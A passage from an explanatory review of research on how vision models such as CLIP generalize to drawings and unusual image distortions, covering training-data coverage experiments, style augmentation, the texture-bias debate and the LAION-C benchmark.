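| None | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| 330 classes that are possible answers | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Only classes that are not possible answers | 27.1 | 36.9 |

Compared with having no sketches, sketches of unrelated subjects raised accuracy by about 7 points in both columns. So CLIP can combine a class it learned from photographs with a style it learned from other subjects, but the bias towards the sketched classes had hidden this ability.

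Besides overlapping less with the answers, the replacement sketches cover more subjects than the 330 classes did, since about 550 ImageNet classes have no counterpart in DomainNet, and they come from a different collection. In a further experiment that partly addresses these differences, the researchers trained on both groups of sketches and then gradually removed the classes that were possible answers, leaving everything else fixed. Accuracy on the 15 unseen classes rose as the overlap shrank, with two exceptions. If sketches were simply useful training data, removing some should not have helped.

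An ordinary classifier trained on class labels shows the same bias as CLIP. It scored 27.4% on the held-out sketches when its training data included no sketches, 22.2% when it included sketches of the 330 classes, and 30.1% when it included sketches of the unrelated subjects.

In the experiment by Kempf and colleagues, a model trained with drawings of other subjects (and the four other domains) reached 36.9%, or 83% of the reference model's 44.3%. This is a useful small-scale comparison for the 2023 pruning experiment on LAION, where CLIP kept 89% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and drawings of many other subjects stayed in the training data. The two setups differ a lot, and the pruned LAION also kept some less similar drawings of the tested classes. But the small loss from pruning is about what one would expect if CLIP were learning the style from the remaining drawings.

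This bias probably has little effect on how a web-trained CLIP handles sketches, since people have put drawings of almost everything on the web. The risk is greater for a style that appears in the training data with only some subjects. Kempf and colleagues point out that nobody can arrange the training classes to avoid overlap when a model's future tasks are unknown.

### How many examples close the gap

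Even the best model without sketches of the tested classes scored 7 points below the reference. To measure how much direct coverage is needed to reach the reference level, the researchers added the missing images in steps, from 5% to 80% of them, while keeping the dataset size constant. Accuracy rose roughly linearly in every domain except quickdraw, and the model needed all of the images to reach the highest accuracy.

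A straight line means that the first tenth of the missing sketches adds about a tenth of the gain, or 1.6 points in the mixture with all the other domains. Accuracy would have risen steeply at the start if a handful of lion sketches were enough to connect "lion" with the style. For quickdraw, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of images, as Udandarao and colleagues had found for concept frequency. The researchers suggest that this is because CLIP starts with almost no ability to recognise quickdraws. The other domains may also follow a logarithm over a wider range, since a short piece of a curve looks fairly straight.

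### The failure on quickdraw

Models trained without quickdraws of the tested classes never scored above 5% on those quickdraws. Including them in training raised accuracy to 51.5%, so the drawings are recognisable. A model trained on all domains, with quickdraws of 330 classes, correctly classified 50.7% of quickdraws from those classes but only 1.7% from the other 15. Learning to classify quickdraws of some classes did not help it classify quickdraws of new ones.

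Kempf and colleagues first considered the captions as a possible cause. DomainNet has no captions, so they generated them from templates, such as "a sketch of a dog". Half of the captions named the domain, and half used a neutral word such as "image" or "picture". Quickdraws look so different from everything else that the model might reduce its loss by placing them all near the captions that say "quickdraw" or "doodle", far from other pictures of the same object. The quickdraw embeddings did form a separate group.

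When the researchers retrained with neutral captions only, the quickdraw embeddings no longer formed a separate group and mixed with those of the other domains. But accuracy on the unseen classes fell slightly, to 0.7%. Sharing a region of the embedding space was evidently not enough for the model to generalize, so the researchers looked at the network's earlier layers.

### Shared features and circuits

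They asked whether the network processes a quickdraw of a lion in the same way as a painting of a lion. For each class and each domain, they averaged the network's internal activations at a given layer. Then, within one domain, they computed the similarity between every pair of classes, which gives a table $K$. A second domain gives a table $L$. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two:

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

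where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the patterns in two tables agree. CKA is high if the classes have the same arrangement in both domains, for example if lions are close to dogs and far from tractors whether the images are clipart or sketches. Quickdraw had the lowest CKA with the other domains, and the difference was larger for the 15 unseen classes.

Similar activations can still come from different computations, so the researchers also compared circuits, meaning the sets of connected neurons that contribute most to an answer. For each class in each domain they proceeded as follows:

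1. They estimated how much the score for the correct class would change if a neuron's activation were set to zero.
2. They kept the 10% of neurons in each layer with the largest effect.
3. For each of these neurons, they found the three earlier neurons that influenced it most and drew a link from each.
4. They compared the resulting networks of neurons between domains, first by the share of neurons in common and then with a Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, a score from 0 to 1 that also takes the pattern of links into account.

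Quickdraw circuits shared the fewest neurons with those of other domains. Their average Weisfeiler–Lehman similarity was 0.218, compared with 0.246 for infographics and between 0.266 and 0.281 for the other four domains.

In a separate analysis of cases where transfer succeeds, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an embedding down into a small number of active features, to count how many of the most important features a class shares between domains. Training on all domains except the test domain, rather than on natural images only, raised the shared proportion by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches. They used models trained on CC-12M because the autoencoder found poor features in the ImageNet-Captions models. CC-12M contains many drawings, so the "natural-only" model had also trained on some.

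Kempf and colleagues conclude that robust generalization requires shared representations and mechanisms. Their measurements are consistent with this conclusion but too weak to establish it. The circuit comparison covers six domains, with one clear failure among them, and the similarity scores differ little. It is also unclear whether sharing circuits causes better generalization. Quickdraws consist of a few crude lines, and their lack of texture, shading and detail could both make the circuits different and make the drawings hard to recognise. The researchers themselves attribute the lack of shared circuits to a lack of shared features in the images. Showing that sharing matters would take an intervention, such as training a network to use the same neurons for quickdraws as for sketches and checking whether accuracy on unseen classes improves.

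### Captions, network size and larger datasets

The ordinary classifier also gained from additional domains. CLIP usually had somewhat higher effective robustness, which Kempf and colleagues suggest is due to richer captions. But when the test domain was left out entirely, the classifier had higher raw accuracy in four of the five domains, including 30.8% against 27.4% on clipart and 10.1% against 4.8% on quickdraw. CLIP's lead was more consistent with partial coverage of the test domain, perhaps because a classifier is even more prone to the shortcut. These results don't contradict the finding by Fang and colleagues that captions contribute little to CLIP's robustness.

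The base datasets ranged from about 0.5 million to 10 million images, whereas LAION-Natural has 57 million. The researchers repeated the experiment on clipart and sketches for the two larger base datasets, CC-3M and CC-12M. The table gives sketch accuracy (%). The figures for ImageNet-Captions differ slightly from the three-run averages above, so they are probably from single runs.

| Base data | Base data only | Other domains, no sketches | Sketches of 330 classes | Other domains and sketches of 330 classes |
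|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 19.6 | 31.8 | 16.4 | 28.6 |
| CC-3M | 31.5 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| CC-12M | 48.3 | 51.2 | 41.7 | 51.7 |

The gain from the other domains shrinks from 12 points to 3 as the base data grow. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to DomainNet's images making up a smaller part of a larger dataset, and to CC-3M and CC-12M already containing drawings. Because of those drawings, these runs can't show what would happen with a much larger collection of pure photographs. The partial-coverage problem is most severe in these runs, where adding sketches of 330 classes to CC-12M lowered accuracy on the other 15 by almost 7 points.

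Kempf and colleagues suggest using LAION-Natural as the base dataset for a larger version of the experiment, but say they lack the computing power. Their experiments took about 25,000 hours, mostly on RTX 2080 graphics cards, which are far slower than the hardware used to train the LAION models.

The template captions are another limitation. Every DomainNet image has a short caption that correctly names its class, in almost the same words as the sentences used for testing. Web captions are often vague or wrong, but they also describe things that a template leaves out, so it is hard to tell which way the templates bias the results. Comparisons between mixtures are fairly safe because all the mixtures use these captions. The exact sizes of the gains and gaps are less likely to hold for web data, particularly since they are based on 15 classes.

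### When a few combinations are enough

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of training data, the diversity of concepts and the share of concept combinations it covered. They found that diversity, not more data alone, drives compositional generalization. As a model trains on more combinations, its representations become linearly factored, meaning that each is a sum of one part per concept.

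A small example shows why such a structure would be so useful. Suppose that the embedding of class $c$ in domain $d$ is

$$e(c,d) = u_c + v_d,$$

with one part for the class and one for the style. Then

$$e(\text{dog},\text{sketch}) = e(\text{dog},\text{photo}) + e(\text{cat},\text{sketch}) - e(\text{cat},\text{photo}),$$

and a model that has the three embeddings on the right needs no sketches of dogs. For DomainNet's 345 classes and six domains, 350 well-chosen combinations would determine all 2,070. Uselis and colleagues prove that a linearly factored structure allows perfect generalization from few combinations. When they tested finished CLIP models and DINO, a network trained on images without text, both did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have the structure only in part.

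The quickdraw result is consistent with this explanation. A model with fully additive representations could have worked out the style from quickdraws of 330 classes and recognised the other 15, but CLIP learned the 330 classes separately. The result also shows that training on most combinations doesn't guarantee generalisation to the rest, since the model had trained on all but 15 of the 2,070.

CLIP's much better results on new combinations of objects need not conflict with this, because combining objects may be an easier task than recognising them in a new style. A dog beside a skateboard looks much like any other dog, and a model can recognise each object from its own part of the image. A change of style alters every part of the dog, including the fur and shading by which the model may have learned to recognise it. Chance overlap with web scenes is an unlikely explanation for the better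 results, since Wiedemer and colleagues found the same relation between object frequency and success in models trained on the generated images of SynthCI-30M, where even more of the test combinations were missing from the training data.

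## Style augmentation and synthetic renditions

When a training set has no sketches or paintings, developers can make substitutes by altering its photographs. Training on altered copies of images is called data augmentation, and some kinds make networks better at recognising real drawings. This may be because the altered copies stop a network from relying on cues that only work in photographs, or because they look a little like drawings and so give the training set some artificial coverage of them.

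### How style transfer works

Style transfer repaints one picture in the manner of another. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, applied it to every image in ImageNet. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) Their procedure for a photograph of a lemur, say, was as follows:

1. They picked a random painting from a collection of 79,434.
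2. A network turned the photograph and the painting into feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, appears at each place in the picture.
3. The program shifted and rescaled each of the photograph's feature maps to give it the same average and spread as the painting's.
4. A second network turned the altered maps back into an image.
5. The new image kept the label "lemur".

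Write $X$ for one of the photograph's feature maps and $Y$ for the matching map of the painting, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The third step is then

$$X' = \sigma(Y)\,\frac{X-\mu(X)}{\sigma(X)} + \mu(Y).$$

The high and low points of the map stay in place, so the lemur keeps its outline and pose, but its fur takes on the colours and brushwork of the painting. Because the painting was chosen at random, the new texture carries no information about the class. The resulting dataset is called Stylized-ImageNet.

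### Texture bias and Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet-trained networks recognise objects mainly by texture. These networks do badly on silhouettes and outline drawings, but that is weak evidence, because such pictures are also unlike anything in the training set. To get around this, the researchers used style transfer to make 1,280 images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted how often a network, or a person, named the shape and how often the texture:

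$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers naming the shape}}{\text{answers naming the shape or the texture}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. A standard ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 81%.

That jump is less surprising given that the second network had trained on over a million photographs with borrowed textures, all labelled by shape, and the test images are also photographs with borrowed textures. Geirhos and colleagues used a different style-transfer algorithm for the test images, so the jump can't come from learning the quirks of one program. But the test images still resemble the network's training images much more than they resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs.

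The table gives accuracy (%) within and across the two datasets, counting an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6 | 79.0 |

Transfer works well only from stylised images to plain photographs. The network trained on stylised images even does better on photographs than on new stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues infer that it learned shape, which both datasets have, while the ImageNet network learned texture, which is useless in the stylised one. In their tests, a network restricted to 9 × 9 pixel patches of the image reached 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, so stylising destroys most of the local cues.

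The range of styles in the training data could also produce the asymmetry. Stylized-ImageNet contains tens of thousands of styles, so a photograph may be little more than another style to a network trained on it. ImageNet lacks this variety because it contains only photographs.

### Results on real renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues compared style transfer with two other kinds of augmentation on ImageNet-R. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment sends each photograph through a network built to compress or enlarge images and disrupts that network, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or flipping their signs, so that the picture comes out distorted but recognisable. The table gives error rates (%) on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes and on ImageNet-R.

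| Model | Photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| With speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| With style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| With AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152 without these augmentations | 6.8 | 58.7 |

The best combination lowered the error rate by almost 11 points without any real renditions in the training data, but CLIP trained on LAION-400M has an error rate of only 26.5% on the same test. Using a deeper ResNet helped about as much as style transfer did, so a gain of five points doesn't have to be explained by style.

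AugMix uses no paintings and did nearly as well as style transfer, which used 79,434. The benefit of augmentation apparently doesn't depend on the brushwork of real paintings.

Augmentation didn't help with every kind of shift. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs and tested them on shops in France. Error rates roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used. They suggest that augmentation may work mainly by counteracting texture bias, which doesn't help if the buildings themselves are different, or that the existing augmentations may not be varied enough to include anything like a French shopfront.

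### Removing a shortcut or adding coverage

The same two explanations apply to drawings. On the shortcut explanation, a network can succeed on ImageNet by recognising texture, but stylised images make texture unreliable. The network then has to learn shape, which works equally well in a sketch. On the coverage explanation, a stylised photograph of a lemur lies between a photograph and a painting, and the network does better on paintings because its training data are now more similar to them.

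To separate these two explanations, a developer could add watercolour textures to training photographs, measure how far watercolours are from oil paintings, cartoons and pencil sketches, and test on all four styles. If the augmentation works through coverage, the gain should shrink with distance from watercolour. If it works by making texture useless as a cue, the network should improve on every style without natural texture, including pencil sketches that look nothing like a watercolour.

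### Measured distances between augmentations and corruptions

The closest work to this experiment concerns corruptions, such as noise and blur, instead of artistic styles. Researchers testing robustness to corruptions normally leave the test corruptions out of the training augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that this isn't enough. For example, superimposing several slightly shifted copies of a photograph produces something very like motion blur, even if blur isn't a listed augmentation.

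To measure such resemblances, they represented every image transformation $t$ by its average effect on a network's embedding $e$ of an image $x$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[e(t(x)) - e(x)\right].$$

The distance from a set of sampled augmentations $A$ to a type of corruption $C$ is the distance from the average corruption to the nearest augmentation:

$$d(A,C) = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \in C}\left[f(c)\right]\right\rVert.$$

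This measure applies nearest-neighbour similarity to ways of altering an image instead of to images. Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum distance because of a small experiment in which they trained on a mixture of noise and motion blur and tested on noise. The error stayed low until the share of noisy training images had fallen almost to zero, so an average distance would have been misleading. Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that drawings require far more examples than noise does.

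For the main experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic augmentations. They tested the networks on 15 corruptions. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of these, but not for brightness. For those 12, networks trained on augmentations closer to the corruption generally made fewer mistakes.

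Larger subsets are more varied, so they usually contain something close to any given corruption. Their variety might also help for other reasons, but the individual cases are evidence that similarity itself matters. Shifted copies reduced the distance to motion blur but not to dissimilar corruptions. In a separate comparison, augmentations that moved or bent the image helped greatly with motion blur, while those that changed its colours didn't help.

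Mintun and colleagues then tested existing methods on new corruptions. They wrote 30 and selected ten that were far from the standard corruptions in the embedding but just as difficult for a network trained with only basic augmentation. The table gives the reduction in error on ImageNet photographs, in percentage points, relative to that network.

| Augmentation | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
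|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| Noise in random patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |

Every augmentation method lost a good part of its benefit on the new corruptions. Robust networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder. Much of the apparent general robustness to corruptions therefore comes from training on augmentations that look like the test corruptions. Some of the benefit remains, and the broader methods keep more of it, but it is uneven. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on one dissimilar type of noise and by about 2 on another corruption.

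This result doesn't automatically apply to drawings, because a corruption changes the pixels and leaves the object as the camera recorded it, while a cartoonist redraws the object and exaggerates parts of it. Mintun and colleagues also say that their distance doesn't cover style transfer, so it can't explain the drop from 5.7 to 1.9. They suggest that style transfer helps mainly with fine-grained corruptions, which are rarer in the new set.

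### Whether shape bias makes networks robust

If the shortcut explanation is right, other ways of increasing shape bias should also make networks more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* with edge maps, white-on-black outlines that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps have almost no texture, so training on them should increase shape bias more than training on stylised photographs. The researchers trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes, always with ordinary photographs in the training set, and counted how many of 100 images with conflicting shape and texture cues each network classified by shape.

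| Added to the photographs | Classified by shape (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 64.69 |
| Photographs in painting styles | 34 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.01 |
| Edge maps in painting styles | 55 | 71.81 |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 71.55 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 78.96 |

Training on edge maps raised shape bias more than training on stylised photographs did, but left the network slightly less robust than before. The most robust network had one of the lowest shape biases. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variation in style makes networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product. Taking styles from other photographs improved robustness nearly as much as taking them from paintings.

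This evidence is about as clear as such evidence gets for corruptions, but it is weaker for drawings. A blurred photograph keeps its texture in some form, unlike a pencil sketch, so a network that ignores texture might gain nothing on blurred photographs and a lot on sketches.

In another experiment, they took a network trained on photographs and used stylised images to adjust only the few parameters that rescale and shift its internal signals. The number of images it classified by shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network must already have had features that respond to shape but given them little weight. This supports part of the shortcut explanation, since the network had learned about shape from photographs but had little need to use it to classify them.

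Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks on real renditions. All were trained on ImageNet images, but with different augmentations and training methods. Three of them show the problem (accuracies are in percent).

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet-Val | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21 | 76.15 | 36.16 | 24.09 |
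| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81 | 60.18 | 40.17 | 30.09 |
| Newer training recipe | 17 | 80.34 | 41.62 | 28.44 |

The network with the newer recipe is slightly more texture-biased than the standard one, yet it recognises about as many renditions as the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This level of accuracy therefore does not require a high shape bias. Raising shape bias from 21% to 81%, which is close to the human figure, raised accuracy by only 4 points on ImageNet-R and 6 on sketches. If texture bias were the main reason that ImageNet networks fail on drawings, removing most of it should have raised accuracy far more.

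Stylised training does seem to have a distinct effect, though. The network trained this way lost 16 points on photographs, which would normally come with a loss on sketches too, but its accuracy on sketches rose. Its effective robustness is therefore well above the standard network's. The newer recipe's gain on renditions, by contrast, comes with a gain on photographs.

Among networks trained without adversarial examples (images altered on purpose to cause errors), Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylised photographs. Including stylised photographs inflates the correlation, because stylised training raised accuracy on them from 37% to 91%, which raises the average. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had the highest accuracy on the two sets of real renditions (46.79% on ImageNet-R and 32.62%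 on ImageNet-Sketch) but scored only 57.5% on the stylised photographs. Evidently, training can cover stylised photographs almost completely without covering drawings to the same extent.

### The dispute over texture bias

The shortcut explanation also assumes that ImageNet networks rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and criticise the cat-with-elephant-skin test. They argue that the borrowed texture has an unfair advantage because it often includes colours and recognisable bits of outline, and because it covers the background as well as the object. They also point out that the human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

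Their alternative was to remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid disrupted the overall shape, and a finer one disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy kept by each network and by the group of 20 human participants.

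| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape broken up | Local shape broken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62 |
| Humans | – | – | 76 |

By this test, the basic ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. The test has its own weaknesses. According to Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, so keeping 80% of accuracy doesn't show that a network could do without texture. Shuffled pieces also look like nothing in ImageNet, and some of the fall to 28% may reflect plain unfamiliarity. (The same confusion between a missing cue and a strange picture had led Geirhos and colleagues to distrust silhouettes.)

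Even if Burgert and colleagues are right, a modified version of the shortcut explanation is still viable. Restyling a photograph disturbs small outlines as well as texture, so it could reduce a network's reliance on local details. But the usual account, in which the network learns to rely on shape instead of textures such as fur, would need revision.

### Changing the source of the styles

Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, came closest to running the separating experiment with real drawings. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of the four PACS domains at a time and tested it on the fourth. During training, they replaced one image in ten with a stylised copy, taking the styles from an outside collection of paintings, from the other training domains, or from other images in the same domain.

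| Source of styles | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 96.29 | 84.60 | 78.81 | 78.90 |
| Other training domains | 96.27 | 83.17 | 78.90 | 79.87 |
| Same domain | 96.45 | 80.81 | 78.85 | 77.83 |

Painting styles added 3.8 points on art, about 1 on sketches and nothing on cartoons, compared with same-domain styles. The gain was largest on the test domain that looks most like paintings, as the coverage explanation predicts. The differences for a second network, AlexNet, followed the same order, at 2.6, 1.7 and −0.8 points.

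Paintings aren't essential even for art, however, since styles from photographs, cartoons and sketches gave about 60% of the extra benefit. The choice of style source matters little overall, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from variety of any kind.

Somavarapu and colleagues also found that stylising made networks better at classifying images by shape but hardly worse at classifying them by texture. The networks seem to have learned to use shape more without giving up texture, the supposed shortcut.

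These results only hint at an answer. The researchers didn't measure how far the styles are from the test domains, and each network had already trained on all three kinds of non-photographic image, or on two if the third was the test domain. A proper test, which none of the studies described here ran, would start from photographs alone, use one style at a time, and report the gain on each type of rendition against its measured distance from that style.

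### Renditions from generators

Synthetic images can also bring in coverage that the developer never intended. If the program that makes them learned from drawings, a classifier trained on its output learns from those drawings at second hand. The methods differ a great deal in this respect:

- AugMix consists of hand-written operations, so it contains no knowledge of drawings.
- DeepAugment uses networks, but Hendrycks and colleagues report that it also works with randomly built, untrained ones. It therefore doesn't need a network that has learned from drawings.
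- Style transfer takes colours and brushwork from real paintings. It doesn't show how a painter simplifies a lemur, because the outline still comes from a photograph.
- Text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture matching a description, can draw the lemur from scratch. Developers usually train them on captioned web images, which include millions of renditions.

*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) reports an experiment of this last kind on DomainNet. The classifiers started with only 20 photographs per class, and diffusion models generated extra training images from prompts that named the style and class, such as "a clipart image of a lion". Accuracy rose considerably on real clipart, paintings and sketches, but only a little on quickdraws. The study suggests that the diffusion models had learned the first three styles better and could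 not produce anything close to the crude lines of a quickdraw.

The study describes the target domains as completely unseen during training, but this is true only of the classifier's real training images. A generator that produces clipart on request has almost certainly trained on clipart, probably including clipart of lions. The classifier then trains on labelled examples of the same combination of object and style on which it will be tested. This is a good solution for a developer who needs to recognise clipart, but it is very weak evidence that a classifier can generalize from photographs to drawings.

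The classifier improved most on styles that the generator had probably seen many examples of, which fits this explanation. The pattern isn't conclusive, because quickdraws may just be unusually hard to transfer to, as they were for Kempf and colleagues' CLIP models. A generator trained only on LAION-Natural would provide a better test. If its synthetic clipart still helped a classifier recognise real clipart, the improvement could not have come from having many drawings in the generator's training data.

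## Test sets designed to fall outside web data

Retraining CLIP without drawings gives a controlled comparison, but only when researchers can obtain and filter the training data. They can instead leave the training data unchanged and test the model on images that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this with six artificial distortions of ImageNet photographs.

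### Why blur and noise no longer count as unseen

The standard benchmark of this kind had been ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts such as pixelation to ImageNet's validation photographs. These corruptions were new to a network trained on clean photographs, but a web crawl also collects blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. When Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms, they easily found pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-C therefore has the same two possible explanations as its high score on sketches. Removing stray images from an old test set doesn't solve this problem, because the training data still includes the test set's domain.

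### Choosing and grading the distortions

The researchers chose six distortions from a larger pool. They wanted distortions that rarely occur on the web and that test abilities useful for recognising objects, such as taking in the whole image despite misleading details.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small tiles, each a different picture of similar colour, replace the original |
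| Glitched | Parts of the picture slide sideways and its colour channels separate |
| Vertical Lines | Short, bent line segments in the local colours replace the picture |
| Geometric Shapes | Between 150 and 1,000 overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it |
| Stickers | Between 100 and 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover it |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Neighbouring squares of a grid become lighter or darker |

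Early tests showed that current models handled simpler distortions well, so the researchers picked distortions that challenged models and varied in difficulty for people. Low scores therefore partly result from this selection, as with ImageNet-A, while high scores are more informative.

Each distortion has five levels of intensity. At the highest level, either people or a medium-sized network (ViT-B) do no better than guessing, and the other levels let accuracy decline gradually from near perfect. To make the test practical for people, Li and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. They selected 273 photographs per class, excluding any that showed objects from two classes. Applying six distortions at five levels gives 131,040 images.

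### Evidence that the distortions are rare

Li and colleagues measured how far each benchmark is from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets of CLIP embeddings:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. A typical LAION-C image is evidently unlike a typical LAION image, but LAION could still contain such images, because a rare style hardly affects an average. A million glitch pictures would make up only 0.25% of LAION-400M. People do make such pictures, and a public tool for producing them inspired the code for the Glitched distortion. Searching LAION for the nearest neighbours of the distorted images would be a better check.

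The LAION-C paper also treats difficulty as a sign of novelty, since models score much lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. But an image can be hard simply because little of the object is visible. The shapes and stickers cover more than 60% of the object at the lowest level and more than 90% at the highest.

A fine-tuning experiment helps to separate these causes. Li and colleagues took a large CLIP network (ViT-H/14) pretrained on two billion LAION images and trained it further on 336,000 photographs with the LAION-C distortions. On the four distortions other than Geometric Shapes and Stickers, its average accuracy rose from 64% to 92%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the network had been failing because it didn't know how to use it. This is better evidence of rarity than the FID, since the extra training should have helped less if LAION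 had already contained many such pictures. (The paper's figures for the other two distortions are inconsistent. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on Geometric Shapes is 64.4% in one table, but the results by intensity in another average 12.3%.)

### Web-trained and ImageNet-trained models

The table shows accuracy (%) on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on LAION-C, averaged over all distortions and levels. Every network except GPT-4o and Gemini used ImageNet labels in its final training, so its results are not zero-shot in CLIP's sense.

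| Model | Pretraining images | ImageNet-Val | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 30 million | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| BEiT-v2, large | ImageNet | 87.4 | 47.7 |
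| EfficientNet-B3 | ImageNet | 82.3 | 33.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | – | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Undisclosed | – | 50.2 |

The largest CLIP networks score almost three times as high as ResNet-50 on LAION-C, but they are also much bigger and more accurate on ordinary photographs, so the gap is weaker evidence for generalization than it appears. The ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION is as accurate on ordinary photographs as the ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but scores 11 points lower on LAION-C. ConvNeXt-B also scores lower than the ViT-B/16 on LAION-C, despite being more accurate on ordinary photographs. On sketches, however, web-trained CLIP was tens of points ahead of ImageNet networks that were equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

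In these comparisons, the advantage of web data disappears when the web contains few images like those in the test, as the coverage explanation predicts. The evidence is thin, though. The networks also differ in architecture and training recipe, and fine-tuning on ImageNet may have made the CLIP networks less robust. Among larger networks, the web-trained one still leads. BEiT-v2, which trained only on ImageNet and its larger version, is about as big as the CLIP ViT-L/14 and nearly as accurate on ordinary photographs, but it scores 10 points lower on LAION-C. That gap comes entirely from Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes, and BEiT-v2 is 21 points ahead on Stickers, so the gap may be due as much to the training method as to the data.

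EVA's lead shows that the amount of pretraining data doesn't decide the ranking either. Its pretraining consisted of filling in hidden parts of images, which resembles the task of recognising an object behind stickers or shapes. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training helps with such images. It can't be sufficient, because BEiT-v2, which also learned by filling in hidden parts, scored under 12% on Geometric Shapes. (EVA and BEiT-v2 both learned with the help of a CLIP network's features, so they may have benefited indirectly from web data.)

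### The comparison with people

Nineteen students took the same test in a darkened laboratory, with a cash bonus for high accuracy. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The warm-up used other distortions, so the participants had no more practice than the models. Each person classified 600 images covering two distortions, which gives 11,400 answers but only about six people per distortion. The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over the five levels.

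| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
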